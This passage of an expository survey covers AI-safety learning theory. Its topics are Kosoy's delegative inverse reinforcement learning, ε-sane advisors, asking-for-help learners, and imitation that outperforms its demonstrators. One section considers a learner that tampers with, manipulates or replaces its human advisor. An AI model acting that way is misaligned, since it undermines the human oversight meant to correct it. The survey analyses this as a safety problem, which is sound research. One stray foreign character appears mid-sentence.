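Every reward $r_n$ lies between 0 and 1, so this weighted average does too. An ordinary mistake, such as wasting a single step, lowers the average by at most about $1/t$, which is 0.001 for a horizon of 1,000 steps and becomes negligible as $t$ grows. Going through the wrong door at the start is a trap, and it lowers the average by 1 whatever the horizon is.

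The learner succeeds if its regret tends to zero as $t$ goes to infinity under every hypothesis it considers possible. Regret is the gap between the learner's expected value and that of the best policy. The learner may use a different policy for each horizon.

### How good the advisor has to be

Let $\alpha(a)$ be the probability that the advisor takes action $a$ after a given history. Kosoy calls her strictly *β-rational* if, after every history and for every action,

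$$\alpha(a) \;\le\; e^{\beta\,(Q(a)-V)}\,\max_{a'}\alpha(a')$$

$Q(a)-V$ is zero for the best action and negative for the others. The condition therefore limits how often she takes a bad action relative to her most frequent one, and this limit shrinks exponentially as the action gets worse.

A soft maximiser meets the condition exactly, because the best action is her likeliest and her odds of taking action $a$ instead are $e^{\beta(Q(a)-V)}$.

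Any β-rational advisor also takes a best action more often than any worse one. If $a$ is her most likely action, the same probability appears on both sides of the condition, so $e^{\beta(Q(a)-V)}$ must be at least 1, which is only possible if $Q(a) = V$.

Many advisors other than soft maximisers meet the condition, including a perfect advisor and a driver with $\beta = 2$ who takes the best road 80% of the time, the second-best 20% and the bad one never. But if she takes the second-best road most often, she fails for every positive $\beta$, even if that road is only slightly worse than the best. This is quite demanding for a condition meant to tolerate human error.

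### Why β has to grow with the horizon

Kosoy's theorem requires β to increase with $t$, but much of this increase comes from the units rather than from the advisor having to become more rational as the learner plans further ahead. The discounted sum of rewards is about $t$ times the weighted average, so a soft maximiser who weighs sums with a fixed rationality level of 1 has a β of about $t$ in Kosoy's units.

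In a simpler example from Kosoy, the reward depends only on the latest action and observation, and the advisor applies a softmax with a constant parameter to the next reward. A difference of 1 in the next reward changes the average value by about $1/t$, so the advisor's β grows in proportion to $t$. The advisor is therefore more rational than the theorem requires, since β only has to grow faster than $t^{2/3}$.

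The restriction to the latest step is essential. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, another gives 0, and a third is a trap that gives 0 now and at every later step. An advisor who looks only at the next reward can't distinguish the last two. With a softmax parameter of 1, she takes each of them 21% of the time, so after ten delegated steps there is about a 91% chance that she has fallen into the trap. In an environment with traps, an advisor has to consider future rewards as well as the next one.

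### The theorem

Each hypothesis in a finite or countably infinite list specifies an environment, a reward function, and an advisor who is β-rational for that environment and reward. If $\beta(t)/t^{2/3}$ tends to infinity with $t$, then some choice of one policy per horizon makes the learner's regret tend to zero under every hypothesis in the list.

The list can include every environment that a computer program can simulate, since that set is countable. Kosoy proves that if any method succeeds on every hypothesis, then so does an ordinary Bayesian learner, which gives each hypothesis a positive prior probability and maximises expected value. The Bayesian learner's average regret, weighted by the prior, cannot exceed that of the successful method, so it tends to zero. A hypothesis with a prior probability of 1% contributes 1% of its regret to that average, so its regret must tend to zero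 too.

The theorem gives no convergence rate for an infinite list of hypotheses. A hypothesis with a tiny prior probability may need an extremely long horizon before the guarantee is useful.

### Where the two-thirds comes from

The proof for a finite list uses a learner that starts with equal probabilities for all $N$ hypotheses and updates them after everything it sees, including the advisor's choices. At each step it calculates the expected loss of every action, which is the average of $V - Q(a)$ over the hypotheses it still considers. It takes the action with the lowest expected loss if that loss is below a threshold $\epsilon$, and otherwise it delegates.

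The learner often acts on poor information if the threshold is high, and often delegates to an advisor who makes mistakes if it is low. Kosoy sets $\epsilon = t^{-1/3}/\beta$. The exponent is easier to understand if we write the expression as $t^{-1/x}/\beta$ and look for the best $x$.

When the learner acts by itself, it loses at most $\epsilon$ per step in expectation. About $t$ steps matter, so the total expected loss is at most roughly $t \cdot t^{-1/x}/\beta = t^{1-1/x}/\beta$.

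The loss from delegating depends on how large the advisor's mistakes are and how often the learner delegates. The advisor takes an action that loses $L$ with probability at most $e^{-\beta L}$, so that action adds at most $L e^{-\beta L}$ to her average loss. This bound is small for large losses, because they are rare, and for small ones. It is largest at $L = 1/\beta$, where it equals $1/(e\beta)$. With $|A|$ actions to choose from, a delegated step therefore loses at most $|A|/(e\beta)$ on average.

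The number of delegations is limited because the learner gains information from each one. The learner delegates only when every action has an expected loss of at least $\epsilon$, which means that the best action differs between hypotheses. The advisor favours the actions that are best under the true hypothesis, so her choice is evidence about which hypothesis is true. Kosoy shows that a delegation reduces the learner's uncertainty, measured by entropy, by at least a constant times $(\beta\epsilon)^2 = t^{-2/x}$ on average. The entropy starts at $\log N$, so the learner can delegate at most about $t^{2/x}$ times, with a total loss of roughly $t^{2/x}/\beta$.

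| x | Loss from acting alone | Loss from delegating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $t^{1/2}/\beta$ | $t/\beta$ |
| 3 | $t^{2/3}/\beta$ | $t^{2/3}/\beta$ |
| 4 | $t^{3/4}/\beta$ | $t^{1/2}/\beta$ |

The larger of the two losses is smallest when they are equal, at $x = 3$. The total is then about $t^{2/3}/\beta$, which tends to zero only if β grows faster than $t^{2/3}$. This is why the proof needs the exponent 2/3, but it doesn't show that every learner would need it.

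The learner can also err by discarding the true hypothesis. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below $t^{-1/3}$, because the information argument breaks down for very improbable hypotheses. The chance of discarding the true one is at most $(N-1)/t^{1/3}$, which also tends to zero.

### A worked example

Kosoy illustrates the theorem with three actions. One is a trap that gives a reward of 0 forever. Another is idle, giving 0 for this step and changing nothing. The third is good and gives 1. The learner knows this but not which action is which, so it has six hypotheses, one for each assignment of the three roles.

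Suppose the horizon is 1,000 steps and β is also 1,000. The idle action loses about 0.001 of average value and the trap loses about 1. The advisor is therefore $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ times as likely to idle as to take the good action, and $e^{-1000}$ times as likely to take the trap. She takes the good action 73% of the time, idles 27% of the time, and practically never takes the trap.

At first, any action the learner picks has a one-in-three chance of being the trap, so it delegates. If the advisor chooses action X, the learner knows that X is safe and assigns a 73% probability to X being the good action. The expected loss of taking X is 27% of 0.001, or 0.00027, which is above the threshold of $1000^{-1/3}/1000 = 0.0001$, so the learner delegates again. If the advisor chooses X a second time, the probability that X is idle drops to 12%, divided equally between two hypotheses. Each is below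 the 10% cut-off, so the learner discards both and takes X from then on. If the advisor chooses Y instead, the learner knows that the third action is the trap, and it keeps delegating until X or Y is three choices ahead.

Across all possible sequences, the learner settles on the good action about 91% of the time and on the idle one about 9% of the time. Its average value is therefore about 0.91, compared with 0.73 for an advisor who makes every decision herself. If the horizon and β are both a million, the advisor behaves as before, but the cut-off falls to 1%. The learner then waits for stronger evidence and averages about 0.99.

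A less rational advisor makes the learner wait longer. With a horizon of 1,000 and $\beta = 100$, exactly $t^{2/3}$, the advisor takes the good action 52.5% of the time and idles 47.5% of the time. An observer would need hundreds of choices to be reasonably sure of her preference. Her chance of taking the trap is still below $e^{-100}$. The theorem can thus hold for an advisor who is almost indifferent between working and idling, but only if she is extremely careful about disasters.

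In this example all the delegation happens at the start, because there is only one state outside the trap. In an environment with more states, the learner might act alone for a long time, reach an unfamiliar state, and start delegating again.

The general bound from the proof is far more pessimistic than the example. With three actions, six hypotheses and β equal to the horizon, it guarantees an average regret below 0.1 only once the horizon reaches nearly 50 billion steps. The theorem shows that delegation works eventually, but gives little indication of how long that takes.

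### Everitt's objection

The AI safety researcher Tom Everitt questioned the result in the comments on Kosoy's post. A soft-maximising advisor takes every action with positive probability unless the action is infinitely bad, and here no action is. The learner avoids traps mainly by delegating to the advisor, so it falls into one with positive probability. If it does, it loses value at every step from then on, and its total loss grows in proportion to time. Everitt asked how the learner could then be sure of getting most of the value.

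Kosoy replied that Everitt was imagining a fixed policy that runs for longer and longer. If such a policy has a fixed probability $p$ of falling into a trap, its total loss over $t$ steps is indeed at least proportional to $pt$. In her setting, the learner's and advisor's policies both depend on the horizon $t$. The probability of falling into a trap is then a function $p(t)$ that tends to zero as $t$ grows, so $p(t)\,t$ grows more slowly than $t$.

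Everitt also asked why the learner wouldn't delegate forever, given that any action might be disastrous. Kosoy answered that value is bounded, so the learner can lose at most 1 to a trap and can accept a small enough chance of one. If it always delegated, it would also suffer from all of the advisor's small mistakes. In the three-action example, an advisor near the limit of the theorem obtains only about half the available value.

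The reply settles the mathematical point, but Everitt's worry still applies if real people have a minimum error rate. Suppose an advisor presses the wrong button once in 100,000 decisions, however much is at stake, and the wrong button is a trap. If the learner delegates $t^{2/3}$ times, a horizon of a million steps means 10,000 delegations and about a 10% chance of disaster. With a horizon of a billion steps, disaster is practically certain. This advisor isn't β-rational in the required sense, because her mistakes don't become rarer as they become more harmful.

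### An advisor who can be corrupted

A learner that relies on a person's choices might do better, by its own standards, if it changed the person. It could tamper with the channel that carries her decisions, manipulate her, or cause her to be replaced. Kosoy calls all of these corruption and assumes nothing about how the advisor behaves afterwards.

The theorem still holds under two conditions. First, the corruption must be *avoidable*, meaning that some policy gets almost all the available value while almost certainly preventing corruption for much longer than the planning horizon. Second, before she is corrupted, the advisor must act as though the learner would respond to corruption by making everything as bad as possible. She then treats corruption like any other trap and almost never takes a step towards it, and the learner learns from her to avoid it too.

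Kosoy considers this degree of aversion "much too strong". By the time an advisor becomes corrupt, the learner may already know enough to notice and carry on without her. Even if it doesn't, its prior beliefs would usually let it do better than the worst possible policy.

Kosoy's *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* (2017) replaces this condition with a more flexible one, based on the loss that the advisor seems to assign to each action, judging by her behaviour. If she takes an action $e^{-\beta L}$ times as often as her favourite, she is acting as though it had a loss of $L$. She may now misjudge individual actions, but whatever policy the learner follows, the losses she seems to assign must add up to at least the true losses, apart from a shortfall that tends to zero as the horizon grows.

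The theorem can also cover partial corruption. Suppose that after some event the advisor underrates the loss from every action by 0.001. Over a horizon of 1,000 steps, her errors add up to about 1. The theorem still applies if she was reluctant enough to let the event happen, treating the step that led to it as about 1 worse than it would be if the corruption were ignored. Total corruption is the extreme case, where she can be corrupted only through an action she would never take. The same $t^{2/3}$ requirement is enough for all these cases.

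### An advisor who is unsure about the world

So far we have assumed that the advisor knows exactly how the world works, which Kosoy calls unrealistic. But the learner still needs her to know something about it. If two worlds look identical until someone opens a door, and neither the learner nor the advisor knows which door is safe, nobody can guarantee a good result.

Kosoy therefore lowers the standard. In her Corollary 1, the advisor assigns probabilities to various environments and is β-rational given those probabilities. The learner doesn't know what the advisor believes or values, but it assumes her beliefs are *calibrated*. If she gives the left door a 90% chance of being safe, then the learner, on finding this out, gives it 90% too. As the horizon grows, the learner's expected value, calculated from the advisor's beliefs, approaches the best that anyone with those beliefs could expect.

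If the advisor is 90% sure that the left door is safe, going left has the highest expected value given her beliefs, 0.9. A learner that started with no idea which door was safe can achieve this by watching her, though it will still be wrong in one case out of ten.

Kosoy sees delegation as a way for designers to pass on what they know without writing it all down in advance. The learner isn't limited to what the advisor knew at the start, because both can learn from experience. If a learner could safely work out which of the environments under consideration is the real one, Corollary 2 gives the stronger result that the learner approaches the best possible value in the real environment.

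Calibration is a strong assumption. If an advisor is overconfident about an unfamiliar danger, the learner will be overconfident too, and will have no independent way to discover the mistake before the harm is done.

### Where real advisors fall short

Kosoy calls the assumption about the advisor "unrealistically strong" even with the allowance for corruption. It requires the best action to be the advisor's most likely action at every step. The learner can therefore surpass her by removing her random mistakes, but not by discovering a good action that she usually overlooks.

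In 2018 Kosoy gave the example of someone who turns down a bet on a chess game against Garry Kasparov. She might want the money but know that she would lose, or she might dislike chess or not care about money. Her refusal doesn't distinguish between these reasons, and a machine that could beat Kasparov would need that information. The theorem's assumptions exclude this case because they require her to be capable of playing the winning moves herself. Kosoy has since studied advisors who only sometimes take a good action, which requires other evidence about the reward.

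Delegation also assumes that the advisor can take over at any moment. The researcher Jessica Taylor pointed out to Kosoy that a person may act sensibly when left alone but not when she inherits a machine's half-finished plan. For example, someone who doesn't understand nuclear reactors wouldn't be a useful advisor if the learner handed over control halfway through building one. Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep a diary of her reasoning, which the learner would have to continue in a form the advisor could follow. This would make the handover easier, but Kosoy hadn't analysed the idea formally.

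The theorem also doesn't account for computing time, and it assumes that the learner's list of hypotheses includes the true one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats both as major open problems. When traps are possible, even approximating the best policy for an uncertain learner is NP-hard, so probably no method stays fast as problems grow. This is true even with only a few deterministic hypotheses. The true hypothesis will normally be missing from the list, because the real world is more complicated than any model a learner could run.

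The same survey sketches a way to deal with some traps without an advisor. The learner starts with actions it knows are safe and uses what it learns from them to identify more safe actions. The goal is to do as well as the best policy that uses only actions the learner can identify as safe in this way. Kosoy notes that with a rich set of hypotheses the learner could identify safe actions only approximately.

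### Learning a user's values in Kosoy's later work

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy proposes a machine that works out what kind of agent the user is and then pursues the user's goals directly, with no advisor standing by to take decisions. She calls this *superimitation*, which means taking a person's policy and producing behaviour that serves the same goals much better.

The machine first has to infer a person's goals from her policy, but whatever she does, she is behaving perfectly if her goal is to do exactly that. Kosoy therefore prefers short explanations. Kosoy's score for a proposed goal is higher the better the policy achieves that goal, and lower the longer it takes to describe the goal and the accompanying beliefs. The goal of doing exactly what the person does takes about as long to describe as her whole policy, so it scores close to zero. The goal of getting home quickly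 is much shorter to describe and explains nearly as much.

This may not always single out the right goals. Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is ideal for two goals, the goals must be equivalent in a certain technical sense. She later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

Superimitation also has a problem that delegation doesn't. The machine can probably infer a person's goals precisely only if the person already pursues them almost perfectly, which leaves almost nothing to improve. If the person is less capable, errors in the inferred goals might cancel the gain from pursuing them better. Kosoy prefers to solve this by giving the machine more computing power, so that it can plan better than the person towards the same goals.

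The full proposal was originally called PreDCA, which *PreDCA*, an overview by another writer, expands as Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. Kosoy renamed it Physicalist Superimitation, and later Computational Superimitation. For each hypothesis about the universe, the machine finds the programs the universe is running and uses the score to decide which are agents. It then looks for the user among them. Suppose the machine starts up in a room with one person, who can see everything it writes, and it can see that person through a camera. The two then affect each other more quickly and directly than the machine and anyone else do. The machine discards any hypothesis that contains no user or more than one. Under each remaining hypothesis it infers what the user wants, and it chooses the policy with the highest expected value across those hypotheses.

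Delegative IRL needed an advisor who would take extreme measures to avoid being corrupted. In the later proposal, the machine infers goals only from the user as she was before it began to influence her, so it gains nothing by manipulating her afterwards.

The standard of success is close to that of Corollary 1. Kosoy counts a machine as aligned if it approximately maximises the user's expected value, judged by the user's own beliefs. She argues that a user deciding whether to switch on a machine could reasonably ask for nothing else, since users have only their own beliefs to go on. The machine can still come to know more than the user by starting from the user's beliefs and seeing more evidence. If it starts from somewhat different beliefs, experience will correct them unless there are traps, in which case the machine might make an irreversible mistake first.

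Kosoy described the proposal in 2023 as informal, with most of the work still to do. One obstacle was that the underlying theory couldn't represent a wish that certain computations not happen, so the machine might have ignored a user's objection to, for instance, simulating someone in pain. She has since reported a solution that seems satisfactory.

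## Learning good actions from weaker advisors and by imitation

If a learner can observe its rewards, it doesn't have to infer what its advisor values. It needs the advisor mainly to help it avoid traps, and she can be a much worse decision-maker than Delegative IRL allows. If it can't observe its rewards, it can copy the advisor's actions and try to leave out her mistakes.

### An advisor who only has to avoid traps

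Delegative IRL required the advisor's most likely action to always be the best one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) drops this requirement. The learner still chooses at each step whether to act or delegate, but it now sees the reward of every state it reaches, and the environment is a finite-state Markov decision process. Kosoy calls an advisor *ε-sane* if, in every state, the advisor never takes an action that loses long-run value and has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is optimal for a long enough horizon.

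With ε = 0.05, a driver could take the best road one morning in ten and a slow one on the other nine, as long as she never drives off a cliff. Always delegating to her would therefore work badly. Kosoy's learner does the following instead:

1. It starts with $N$ equally probable hypotheses. Each describes how the world responds to actions and how often the advisor takes each action.
2. At the start of every interval of $T$ steps, it draws one hypothesis at random, according to their current probabilities. It then plans to act optimally as though that hypothesis were true.
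3. Before each planned action, it checks whether the advisor sometimes takes that action in this state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because she never steps into a trap, and the learner takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
4. After each step it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and any choice the advisor made. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

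(If it discards the hypothesis it was following, it takes any action it knows to be safe until the interval ends, and delegates if there isn't one.)

Suppose the learner crosses a river every day, and an old bridge is faster than the ring road if it is sound. Under one hypothesis, the bridge is sound and the advisor uses it on 10% of days. Under the other, it is about to collapse and she never uses it. Whenever the learner plans to take the bridge, it delegates that day's trip to the advisor. The first time she takes the bridge, the learner knows that it is sound and uses it every day from then on, although she still takes the ring road nine days out of ten. If she keeps to the ring road, the learner gradually loses confidence that the bridge is sound. If it gives up on the bridge once that confidence falls below 5%, it does so after 28 delegated trips. If the bridge is sound, there is about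 a 5% chance of this.

The threshold lets the learner take small risks. Without it, one unlikely hypothesis under which the advisor avoids an action could keep the learner delegating for a very long time.

### How much the learner loses

Write $t = 1/(1-\gamma)$ for the planning horizon in steps. Kosoy's bound on the average loss per step has four parts. Leaving out everything except $t$, $T$ and η, they are:

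| Source of the loss | Size |
|---|---|
| Discarding the true hypothesis | $\eta$ |
| Ending an interval in a worse state than necessary | $1/T$ |
| Following a wrong hypothesis until the rewards expose it | $\sqrt{T/(t\eta)}$ |
| Delegating | $T/(t\eta^2)$ |

Longer intervals give each plan more time to produce results, but they commit the learner to a wrong hypothesis for longer. Setting $T = t^{1/4}$ and $\eta = t^{-1/4}$ makes all four parts equal to $t^{-1/4}$. Multiplying by $t$ gives a total loss of order $t^{3/4}$, or $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$. This grows more slowly than the horizon, so the average loss goes to zero. The designer has to choose $T$ and $\eta$ in advance to suit the horizon.

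The learner delegates only on the order of $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ times. As in Delegative IRL, this number is limited because the advisor's choices give the learner information. When the learner delegates because of a planned action, the advisor takes that action with probability above ε under the hypothesis the learner is following, and never takes it under some other hypothesis the learner still considers possible. Each delegation reduces the learner's uncertainty by at least about ηε on average, so the learner delegates at most about $\log N/(\eta\varepsilon)$ times.

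If we leave out constants, a learner with a horizon of 10,000 steps delegates about 10 times and loses 1,000 in total, or 0.1 per step. With a horizon of 100 million steps, it delegates about 100 times and loses 0.01 per step. The constants are large, however. The loss bound grows slightly faster than $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses, so ten times as many hypotheses make the bound more than 30 times as large.

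### What the weaker assumption costs

The table compares this result with Delegative IRL for an advisor whose β is equal to the horizon.

| | Delegative IRL | Delegative reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | The learner never sees them | The learner sees them |
| Environment | Can depend on the whole history | Finitely many states |
| Advisor's best action | Her most likely action | Probability above ε |
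| Advisor's chance of entering a trap | Extremely small | Zero |
| Total loss over horizon $t$ | About $t^{2/3}$ | About $t^{3/4}$ |
| Delegations | About $t^{2/3}$ | About $t^{1/4}$ |

The first row has the biggest drawback. A learner that sees its rewards can discover that the advisor usually takes the wrong road, but this doesn't help if only a person can judge whether the goal has been met.

An ε-sane advisor must also never take an action that leads into a trap. A soft maximiser takes every action with some probability, so she cannot meet this requirement in an environment with traps, however high her β. The學 learner treats an action as safe once it is sure that the advisor sometimes takes it, so a single mistake by her could teach it to enter a trap repeatedly. Kosoy has said that the result extends easily to an advisor who takes unsafe actions much less often than ε, but had worked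 out the details only for one who never takes them.

Kosoy's original essay, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, also covers states in which the advice and the reward signal are no longer reliable. If the advisor avoids such states, the learner does too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate, says in its announcement *New paper* (2019) that the learner is protected from harmful changes to itself for the same reason.

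### Disasters the advisor can't prevent

The essay calls its assumption "still unrealistic for humans in the real world" because the advisor has to be able to avoid every catastrophe on her own. If a disaster could strike on any day until someone prevents it, every day of delay loses some long-run value, so only an advisor who prevents it as quickly as possible is sane, and a person who could do that would have little need of the machine.

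Kosoy therefore developed a variant that separates dangerous states, where a disaster is possible at every step, from safe ones, where someone has already dealt with the threat. The advisor must avoid all traps in the safe states. In the dangerous ones, she may let a disaster happen with a small probability δ per step, but she must still have some chance of taking the right action.

One of Kosoy's examples amounts to a bomb that someone can disarm with a code of $n$ binary digits. The advisor recognises the right code once all of it is on the screen, but until then she types and deletes at random. With 100 digits, she would need something like $2^{100}$ steps, so the bomb is practically certain to go off first. The learner has a short list of candidate codes. It can type each one in about 100 steps and then delegate to see whether she confirms it. If δ is $n^{-5}$ and the horizon is about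 $n^6$ steps, the learner's chance of disaster goes to zero as $n$ grows, while hers goes to one. (The learner's bound falls only as $n^{-1/4}$, which is very slow.)

The learner succeeds here because it can search better than the advisor, but it still depends on her ability to tell the right code from a wrong one.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

With finitely many states, a learner that lives long enough can ask about every one of them. A driverless car never sees exactly the same street twice, so it has to judge whether what it learned on one street applies to another. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study this problem with an advisor whom they call a mentor. At each step $t$ the learner sees an input $x_t$ and either acts or asks the advisor what she would do. An action $y_t$ avoids catastrophe with probability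 $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$, and the learner tries to maximise the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

which is its chance of getting through all $T$ steps ($T$ is now the total number of steps). The product is much less forgiving than an average. If every action is 99.9% safe, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 37%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 is about 0.005%. The usual goal in learning theory, an average loss that goes to zero, is therefore too weak, and Plaut and colleagues want the total risk to approach the advisor's own.

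The learner never sees these probabilities, only the advisor's answers, so it needs a reason to apply an answer to a new case. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the advisor's action for input $x$, then for any other input $x'$

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Using her answer for a similar case changes the risk by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the cases. For example, the treatment she chose for a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be about as safe for an otherwise similar spot of 3.1 mm.

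This isn't enough by itself. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help predict it in the next. With $L = 1$, a wrong action adds at most 0.005 percentage points to the risk at any one step. But a learner that has asked about very few sections guesses wrong about half the time, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million steps is about four in a million, even though the advisor is perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the share of steps on which it asks the advisor tends to zero as the number of steps grows.

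They get a positive result by also assuming that the advisor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. (Formally, the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the inputs aren't too concentrated.) The learner gives each candidate policy a weight. At random times it asks the advisor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with her. At other times it picks a policy according to the weights. It takes the action that policy proposes if the advisor has chosen the same action for a sufficiently similar input, and otherwise asks her.

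The weights limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the similarity check limits how much risk each mistake adds. With one-dimensional inputs, the learner makes about $T^{1/3}$ mistakes and each adds at most about $T^{-2/3}$ to the risk, for a total extra risk of about $T^{-1/3}$. Over a million steps, that is 100 mistakes and an extra risk of about 1%, leaving out constants and logarithms. The learner asks the advisor on about 100,000 of those steps.

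The numbers get much worse with more dimensions. In $n$ dimensions, the number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, which is about 720,000 for ten dimensions and a million steps. Real inputs such as camera images have far more than ten dimensions, although a good summary of them may not have that many.

A learner can avoid catastrophe without doing its job well, as a car does if it never leaves the garage. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes with rewards and traps. It shows that a learner with a general guarantee against catastrophe also earns almost as much reward as the advisor would have from the same starting point. The learner never uses the values of μ, so its guarantee holds for every μ that satisfies local generalisation, including ones built from the chances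 of reaching particular states. The learner therefore ends up in states about as good as those the advisor would reach. Both its total loss and its number of questions grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$.

These learners approach the advisor's performance, while Kosoy's approaches the best possible. Plaut and colleagues also assume that the advisor always gives the same answer to the same input. This allows for an advisor who makes mistakes, but not for a soft maximiser, which chooses randomly. If the advisor's own policy would probably end in a catastrophe, the guarantee allows the learner the same risk. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no advisor is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application. The learner must also recognise unfamiliar inputs perfectly, which nobody yet knows how to do.

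### Copying a person without her random mistakes

A learner can imitate an advisor without seeing rewards or being able to ask the advisor questions, but if it copies the advisor exactly, it also copies the mistakes. The driver with $\beta = 2$, who chooses among three roads worth 1, 0.9 and 0, obtains 0.89 on average, and so does a perfect copy of her. A learner that always takes the road she chooses most often obtains 1.

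There is also a middle way, which is to *sharpen* the copied distribution by raising each probability to a power $k$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If her noise is on single actions,

$$P(a\mid s)^k \;\propto\; e^{k\beta Q(s,a)}$$

so the sharpened copy is a soft maximiser with rationality level $k\beta$. Taking $k = 5$ turns $\beta = 2$ into $\beta = 10$, which raises the average value to 0.97. The learner doesn't need to know β or any of the values. It does need enough data, because she takes the best road on 51% of trips and the second-best on 42%. After 100 trips, there is about a one-in-six chance that she has taken the second-best road most often. After 1,000 trips, the chance is about one in a thousand.

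Sharpening removes the advisor's slips but not the plans she made to allow for them. For example, if a traveller usually takes the direct train because she often misses connections, a sharpened copy of her will always take it, even if the copy would never miss a connection.

Favouring the driver's more frequent choices also makes systematic errors worse. Suppose a faulty satnav sends her down the bad road on 60% of trips, and she takes the best road on 30% and the second-best on 10%. A plain copy of her choices scores 0.39 on average. Squaring the probabilities lowers this to 0.22, and always taking the most frequent road lowers it to 0.

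The same thing happens when a learner copies many people, because choosing the most common action amounts to a majority vote. Suppose each driver takes the correct turn at 70% of junctions. The table shows how often the majority is correct.

| Drivers' errors | One driver | Majority of 11 | Majority of a huge crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 92% | 100% |
| A misleading sign fools everyone at a fifth of junctions; other errors are independent | 70% | 80% | 80% |
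| Everyone errs at the same junctions | 70% | 70% | 70% |

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a formula for cases in between, developed for language models that vote on an answer. The formula assumes that each voter's errors depend on a hidden, normally distributed score, and that the scores of any two voters have correlation ρ. If each voter is right with probability α, the accuracy of an infinitely large crowd is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)/\sqrt{\rho})$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the crowd is right 95% of the time when ρ is 0.1, but only 77% of the time when ρ is 0.5.

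Shared errors can be very common in practice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), language models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which model that was.

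### Chess models that beat the players they copied

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a model trained to imitate people can outperform them by removing their mistakes. They trained neural networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next move in human chess games from Lichess. Each network trained only on games between players rated up to a set limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. They did not give the networks the players' ratings, the rules or a picture of the board. They then measured each network's rating in 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

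Lowering a network's *sampling temperature*, which corresponds to $1/k$, sharpens its choices. A temperature of 1 reproduces the predicted distribution, and a temperature of 0.001 almost always gives the most probable continuation. At 0.001, the networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. The 1000 network reached about 1450, and by the usual rating formula a player at that level should score about 93% against the best players in its training data. Neither network beat its limit at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues prove why in a simplified setting where all the experts face the same situations. In that setting, a copy of the whole group earns the average of its members' earnings, which can't be more than the best member earns.

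They also used Stockfish to assess the moves of the 1000 network at different temperatures:

| Temperature | Average estimated chance of winning | Moves that match Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The average gain of 2.15 percentage points per move came mostly from a few positions where the gain was much larger. One would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves but occasionally make a serious blunder, and different players blunder in different positions.

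The network with a limit of 1500 didn't play above it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player with added noise, but that a 1500 player isn't a 2000 player with added noise. A 1500 player may stay below 2000 because of things that all players at that level fail to see. In support, they found that moves in common positions varied less in the data with higher rating limits. This evidence is indirect, because players can also vary their moves when several are equally good, and a fall in variety doesn't show that the remaining errors are shared.

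The voting comparison isn't exact either. Most positions after about move 15 occur only once in the data, so there is no set of votes to count. The network's success depends instead on how well it treats similar positions alike. Zhang and colleagues also point out that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

### Combining people who know different things

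Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed up in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* with a world of made-up facts, in which they could control what each simulated expert knew. They trained the language model GPT-2 on short texts by these experts and then had it complete the facts.

When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. For any given fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 spread their guesses over many wrong ones, so the right answer was the most common. At a temperature of 1, the model was only about as accurate as a single expert.

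Abreu and colleagues point out that people often share misconceptions. A model that imitates them can still do better than any one of them if they write mostly about what they know. For example, lawyers write more about law than other people do, so the most common written answer to a legal question may be right even if most people would get it wrong. In the experiments, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about their own areas.

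They also tested questions that no single expert could answer, because one expert knew the first half of the answer and another the second. A larger model, with a billion parameters, got 34% of these right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Its score rose to more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. This goes beyond removing noise, because the right answer wasn't in the training data.

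A learner can also try to estimate how skilled each demonstrator is and give more weight to the better ones. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) tests such a method on simulated demonstrators with known levels of expertise on a scale from 0 to 1. When the levels ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimates were off by less than 0.004. When all the levels were between 0.05 and 0.15, the errors rose to around 0.1 on most tasks, about as large as the levels, and the method tended to label bad demonstrations as good. A second stage of training corrected most of these labels.

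## The view that human mistakes have structure and should be modelled

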